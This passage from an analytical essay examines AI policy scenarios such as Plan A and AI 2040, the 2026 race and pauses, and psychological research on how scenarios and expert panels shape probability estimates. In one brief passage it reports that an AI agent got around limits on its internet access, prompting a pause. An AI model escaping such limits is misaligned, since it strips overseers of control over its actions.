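The mutual inspections of 2029 are a good step to test, because everything later depends on them. Hamamoto's summary of the other plans gives reason to doubt that the United States would agree to them. In Plan C, China insists on checking compliance for itself, and talks fail because Washington won't let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Foreign inspectors are also out of the question in Plan B, yet in Plan A the same country, facing the same technology, lets them in.

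Only the president's decision explains the difference. Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries follow their incentives. That assumption is reasonable in advice to Washington, but the step then fails the group's own test unless the benefits of admitting inspectors outweigh the drawbacks. American companies would have to publish their methods and lose their lead, and they would lobby hard against it.

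Fear could change the president's mind. In tportal's Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo says he expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will already be part of the debate by then. But a frightened president could just as well choose Plan B and attack China's data centres. The scenario needs enough alarm to overcome the companies' objections, and a president who then chooses to trust inspections.

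If the inspectors do get in, the next problem is hidden chips. The scenario measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia. It treats 2,800 of these as about 0.001 per cent of the world's total, which implies about 280 million in all. After the first searches, 0.5 per cent is still missing, equivalent to 1.4 million chips worth about $9 billion at the scenario's prices. By 2034 the world has the equivalent of 60 billion, so if the hidden stock did not grow, it would be about one part in 43,000 of the total.

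A cheat could still gain on the rest of the world through better algorithms, and Plan A publishes nearly all of them. The defence against cheating therefore works only if breakthroughs that need little computing power are rare. In the discussion of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one participant defended this assumption by arguing that few such breakthroughs have happened. A single such breakthrough would undo much of the calculation, but on this record, checking for cheating looks more plausible than the decision to allow such checks.

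The agreement's date is another weak point. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that there was an even chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. In the scenario, that would have happened in 2030 without the agreement. By his own guess, the 2029 agreement has about a 50 per cent chance of coming too late. In August, the group had suggested that the United States could start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement afterwards. One of its proposals would let companies automate research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

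### Objections to Plan A

Semafor's reviewer wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", with world leaders suddenly putting humanity before politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied in Semafor's *View* that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more compelling. His reply fits the document's purpose but does not address the reviewer's doubt that leaders would act this way.

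*Additional research for Plan A* reports an objection to the design from Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, who worries about "dry tinder". Under the plan, the world keeps building data centres while regulators stop companies from using them to improve AI. If the rules collapsed, companies could redirect all that computing power at once, and the takeoff could be faster than if nobody had slowed down. Destroying the data centres would prevent this, if governments carried out the threat to do so. The post suggests a variant that limits computing power itself, which would also be easier to enforce but would probably reduce the economic growth that helps make Plan A attractive.

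The economic figures have also drawn criticism. Output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, nearly three times the long-run rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that such a year is realistic. Accounts of the scenario also differ on employment. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the summary of a July interview, puts 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, while Hamamoto, reading the scenario in October, found 17 per cent in 2038. The authors are uncertain about these numbers and stand by only the general picture of an economy transformed by AI.

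According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection, and in some ways the best, is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to pay for a slowdown. Scenario scrutiny cannot answer this objection because the scenario assumes the danger from the start, so a policy can pass every step of the test and still be a waste of money.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, try to avoid that bet. They think the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI R&D, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They want governments to set thresholds for severe risk now, and to push companies away from the riskiest research only if AI crosses those thresholds. Each measure should have little downside even if the danger never appears. Their list includes research on verifying agreements between countries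 that distrust each other, which the AI Futures Project also wants funded now, although the two groups disagree about which future is the default.

Plan A's authors have scrutinized its last step less than the earlier ones. In this step, around 2040, people hand many of the remaining problems to AI systems. In the Alignment Forum discussion, one author conceded that making AIs philosophically competent enough for this may be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully. Nobody yet knows whether the ten years the plan provides will be enough.

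### Benefits without the politics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took almost the opposite approach in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He set the risks aside and described what powerful AI could do if everything went right. His central estimate is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that more intelligence helps to find ideas and design experiments, but cells still take time to grow and trials still need patients, so he expects progress to be about ten times faster, not a thousand times.

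This method can help in judging the size of an opportunity, because it separates problems that more intelligence would solve from those that need time, data or consent. It is much less useful for judging who gets the benefits, because Amodei mostly assumes that the politics deciding this will go well. He is more cautious about peace and government, where he does not think AI automatically favours democracy. He suggests that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI and use it to win other countries over.

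Scenario scrutiny is useful here. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what a country that wins the AI race would do in the year before its rival catches up. It could attack the rival's programme, share the technology or just enjoy the growth, and each choice leads to a different future. Amodei's hopes for democracy depend on that choice, unlike his estimate for medicine.

In *AI 2040*, fees for computing power and robots fund payments to every American adult of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People in other countries receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so the gap widens from about 38-fold to about 110-fold. *AI 2040* calls this "a concession to political reality" and does not present it as fair. The scenario is therefore realistic about how much money America would share, although it assumes that America would be generous with its lead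 in AI.

Together, the two works also give a rough idea of the harm that waiting would do. Amodei's powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is close to the level that *AI 2040* reaches in 2035 with Plan A and in late 2030 with Plan D. By that measure, Plan A delays most of the medical benefits he describes by about five years, though it delays superintelligence by ten. If AI makes medical progress ten times faster, each year of delay postpones a decade's worth of cures. Many people would die waiting, so the plan is justified only if the danger is roughly as large as *AI 2040* claims.

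### The race in the summer and autumn of 2026

Within weeks of the scenario's publication, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to set the pace of automated AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the companies to have outside evaluators on the inside, for industry coordination and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

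Some companies also paused work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks. After an agent got around the limits on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model.

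These pauses are some evidence against the default. The AI Futures Project had not expected the leader of the race to slow down alone to reduce existential risk, and OpenAI did slow down without a law or a treaty. But it did so after its own agents had escaped their limits, and the August pause ended in time for OpenAI to begin releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Lifland's definition of Plan C requires a slowdown of at least a month, so the August pause alone would not have qualified. The September pause could qualify if it lasts.

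Governments have done less. In July Trump still called AI a race and said that whoever wins it "is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord resembles the transparency law that Congress passes in 2027 in the scenario, and that law does not fundamentally change the race.

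Talks with China are ahead of the scenario's schedule. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Afterwards the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence. The two governments had little to build on. Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* lists a first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and a joint statement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

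A dialogue between rivals is compatible with both Plan A and Plan D, since they can warn each other about accidents and keep racing. Plan A begins when the two countries declare their chips and admit each other's inspectors, which neither has publicly agreed to do. Their next exchange is due by November.

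## What scenarios do to probability judgements: experiments and expert panels

The AI Futures Project published probabilities for its plans, while the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations gave none for their scenarios. Readers form their own estimates either way. Psychologists began studying how stories affect such estimates long before anyone wrote AGI scenarios, and forecasters have more recently asked experts how likely particular AI futures are.

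### When a story seems likelier than its ending

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events.

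The second figure should not be higher, because every future that contains both the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion probably made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory answers. But people also make the mistake when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

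People make this mistake less often when they count cases. In a question about heart attacks, 65 per cent of participants made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25 per cent did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. The same method works for an AI story, where a reader can imagine 1,000 possible futures and count how many are left after each step. The probabilities here are invented.

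| Step in the story | Chance, given the earlier steps | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An American company automates most of its AI research | 50% | 500 |
| Chinese spies steal its best model | 40% | 200 |
| The US government takes over the company | 50% | 100 |
| The two countries sign a treaty limiting AI | 30% | 30 |
| The treaty collapses | 50% | 15 |

The whole story happens in 15 of the 1,000 futures, or 1.5 per cent. The two countries must be at least as likely to sign such a treaty and see it collapse, because that can also happen without a theft or a government takeover. Yet someone who has just read about the theft and the takeover may well give the whole story a 5 per cent chance, while someone asked only about a failed treaty might say 2 per cent.

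These two answers are inconsistent, but either could be the wrong one. The first reader may have been carried away by the plot, or the second may have overlooked an obvious way for a treaty to come about. A good scenario can justifiably raise a reader's estimate of its ending by showing her a route she had missed, but that route can't be more likely than the ending itself.

AI researchers' answers have shown the same pattern. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. It asked one random group how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause this outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure ought to be lower, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause the disaster. Different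 people answered the two questions, so some of the gap could be chance, but AI Impacts' 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

### When the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent

A set of scenarios can also distort judgement by making too many futures seem likely. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. The scenarios split broad possibilities into several specific ones, which is called unpacking. As the experts considered each specific future, they found reasons why it might happen, and so they assigned probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

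Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were better at ordinary forecasting, but the scenario exercises inflated their total probabilities more. They found nearly every story at least somewhat plausible, whereas hedgehogs tended to dismiss stories that didn't fit their theory.

A simpler experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students put the probability of a natural cause at 58 per cent on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their averages were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, a total of 73 per cent.

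Scaling the answers back down to 100 per cent doesn't fully correct the distortion. Suppose an expert first gives 70 per cent to a united Canada and 30 per cent to secession. She then reads three stories about each outcome, and gives the stories of unity 30, 25 and 25 per cent and the stories of secession 20, 15 and 10. The total is 125. Dividing each figure by 1.25 leaves unity at 64 per cent and secession at 36, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. The same could happen to an official who reads the five British AI scenarios and finds each fairly believable.

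### When scenarios help

People's estimates are often too narrow as well as inconsistent, and scenarios can widen them. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reported experiments in which students' ranges for uncertain quantities generally became wider after they worked with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because when people give ranges they are 90 per cent sure of, they tend to miss the true value much more than one time in ten. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias against another, because a vivid story gets people to take seriously a future that overconfidence would have made them ignore.

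Experienced planners react less predictably. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis and colleagues (2015) found that scenarios did not reliably make transport experts less confident. The experts judged an investment more favourably after reading a scenario in which it would be useful, and less favourably after one in which it wouldn't. After reading several scenarios, they tended to prefer flexible options.

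Scenarios can improve a decision without improving anyone's probability estimates, as long as they are varied. A single story such as *AI 2027* helps less. Its two endings differ in who survives, but both include superintelligence by 2028, so readers get no practice in imagining slower AI progress.

### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI scenarios comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues including Narayanan (2025), reports the first three surveys of a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel chose between three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as a human professional of 2025, and was told to ignore how widely people use AI.

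- **Slow:** AI handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can unload some dishwashers, slowly and with occasional help.
- **Moderate:** AI handles nearly all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI shortens years of research to months or days, no freelance programmer can beat it, and it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

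Experts, superforecasters and the public all leaned towards moderate progress. On average, experts gave slow progress a probability of 28 per cent, moderate progress 49 per cent and rapid progress 23 per cent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14 per cent, and the public gave it 26 per cent.

The public's figure is strange, because the same people expected less than the experts on most specific measures.

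| Forecast for 2030 | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the rapid scenario (average) | 23% | 26% |
| US working hours assisted by generative AI (median) | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars (median) | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (median) | 75% | 50% |

Someone who expects AI to do worse at mathematics should also think it less likely that AI will do nearly everything better than people. The conjunction fallacy is one possible explanation, since the rapid scenario is a long list of vivid achievements. Another is that people who are unsure tend to start from equal shares, as Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in experiments published in 2005. With three options, each share would be 33 per cent. The survey avoided Tetlock's inflated totals by making the three shares add up to 100, but splitting rapid progress into two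 scenarios might still have raised its combined share.

The survey's wording creates a further difficulty, because it asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match, not directly how likely each scenario was. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23 per cent chance that everybody will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would answer 23 per cent, though the first thinks rapid progress is impossible. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless present the average answer as a 23 per cent chance that the world will most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

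They also describe slow progress as a plateau close to current levels. This description fits the answers only loosely, because the slow scenario includes robots that unload dishwashers, and a panellist who expected AI to stall completely would still have had to choose it as the nearest match. The scenario's programming standard has also dated quickly. By May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, but they were already twice as long as the jobs in the scenario, which was meant to represent slow progress up to 2030.

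### What the economy would do in each scenario

In a later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) directly asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for the probabilities of the same three scenarios. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4 per cent, leaving 38.6 per cent for slow progress.

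Respondents also forecast the economy in each scenario. Taking all scenarios into account, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5 per cent a year, slightly above the usual official projections. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5 per cent. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and they attribute about half of the fall to AI.

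That is far from the 18 per cent a year in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, even though AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The economists pointed to slow adoption, bottlenecks and the history of earlier technologies, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI will improve. They could not have separated the two by asking only about growth.

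### How the panels have done so far

Panels like these have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted, among other things, the best scores on three AI tests by June 2025. The institute reports that experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that occurred, and that superforecasters had underestimated progress even more.

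The newer panel has had similar trouble. Its median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and only 23 per cent of experts expected 90 per cent or more. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the harder fourth tier.

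The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. Experts predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take until early 2027 at one doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates METR has found.

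These misses are a good reason to expect faster progress on tests than the panels do. They are a weaker reason to raise the probability of the rapid scenario, which also requires robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. Robotics was the limitation panellists agreed on most. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, for example by expecting a higher score on SWE-bench Verified for 2025 than AI achieved.

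Superforecasters are not clearly more reliable than the experts. In Murphy and colleagues' surveys, the two groups gave statistically indistinguishable answers on 69 per cent of the forecasts about AI progress, and superforecasters expected less progress on most of the others. A good record in forecasting politics may not help much with AI. Convergence Analysis cites a study of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the site's predictions narrowly beat chance.

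### What people expect in the long run

The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. Experts thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Superforecasters most often chose a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, in 2025, but by spring 2026 they most often chose the century level. The public's ratings were closer to the decade level in 2025 and hardly changed. By 2026 experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance to the century level, 24 per cent to a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and 11 per cent to a change as large as the rise of humans.

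Experts in the same 2026 survey also forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey's definition requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system can do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperforms about nine in ten colleagues. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median year is 2050, but only on the condition that this happens, which is easy to leave out when reporting the date. The experts are therefore giving only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and the date with an even chance is some years later.

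Views differ most on whether advanced AI will be good for humanity. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68.3 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and 59 per cent of the pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most AI researchers therefore treat a good future as the default, in the sense of the most likely one, but many of them also see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

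Discussion does not necessarily narrow such differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued about extinction for months and earned rewards for persuading each other, but they ended almost as far apart as they began. The final median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

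### Should a scenario come with a probability?

Climate scientists have also argued over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published a large set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely each was. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, objected in *Nature* in 2001 that policymakers needed probabilities and that people would make their own guesses without them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, so giving probabilities would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

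Schneider's fear largely came true with a later pathway called RCP8.5, the highest of four that climate modellers used. In it, greenhouse gases and other human influences add 8.5 watts of warming per square metre by 2100. Many studies and news reports presented it as "business as usual", meaning where the world was heading. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway would generally require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century.

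RCP8.5's developers shared the blame with readers for a scenario of unchanged policy being treated as the most likely future. They had called it a business-as-usual case, meaning a world without climate policy, but had also assumed a large population and slow improvements in energy efficiency. A rough probability attached to each pathway would have made the mistake harder to make. RCP8.5 was still useful for describing the recent past, since Christopher Schwalm and colleagues showed in 2020 that total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it.

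Sarma and colleagues, in their 2026 report for RAND, argue for worrying less about probabilities. They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios, then preparing for those that are plausible, consequential and not yet covered by existing plans. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. The report also warns against planning around futures that merely seem comfortable and probable. It adds that an official who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little from that about whether her own decision would change it.

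This is good advice for choosing what to think about, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. Calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of likelihood, and a department that can't prepare for everything has to rank the risks somehow. RAND's report, for example, accepts that AI progress could stall for years but doesn't develop that possibility in detail. Its default, chosen without giving a probability, is mostly that current trends in investment and improvement continue.

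Planners often need only a rough probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if rapid progress came. It is worth buying if the chance of rapid progress is above 1 per cent, which is true on both the superforecasters' estimate of 14 per cent and the public's of 26 per cent. If the safeguard costs £200 million, the threshold rises to 20 per cent, and it is worth buying on the public's estimate but not on the superforecasters'. A scenario could include a range of probabilities so that planners can check whether their decision changes within it.

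RAND also recommends a different remedy for the complaint about the official's own decision, which is to ask for forecasts that depend on a condition. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot study with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who estimated how fast AI would accelerate and what would follow if AI systems achieved particular results on tests. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) includes many questions about harm under different scenarios for AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress adds. This comparison is imperfect because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as how hard countries were racing. But it gives scenarios a clear use as conditions in forecasts, and forecasters don't have to believe the story to answer the question.

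### Forecasts that change the future

A probability is also harder to interpret if publishing it changes the outcome. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity, and their main example is Moore's Law. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. The American chip industry used this as the baseline for its shared plans, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do the same. Moore said that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

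Forecasts of AGI could work similarly. A prediction that AGI is close attracts money and talent, which may bring it closer, but the prediction may also frighten governments into slowing development. AI company employees and AI forecasters also know each other and read the same things, so a mistaken forecast can spread through both groups.

It is difficult to show that one scenario changed a policy. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but there is no clear evidence that it led to any decision. Markets react faster. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that American unemployment is above 10 per cent, and share prices have crashed. Citrini described it as a scenario, not a prediction. The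 next day American shares fell, and some of the companies that suffer in the memo, such as DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply.

Press reports linked the losses to the memo, although investors were also worried about new tariffs that day. The fall shows at most that some investors had given such a future too little thought or expected other investors to panic, so it is not evidence that the story will come true. Either reaction is possible even when a scenario came with no probability estimate. Low unemployment in June 2028 would not settle whether the memo was wrong, because companies and governments will have had two years to act on the warning.
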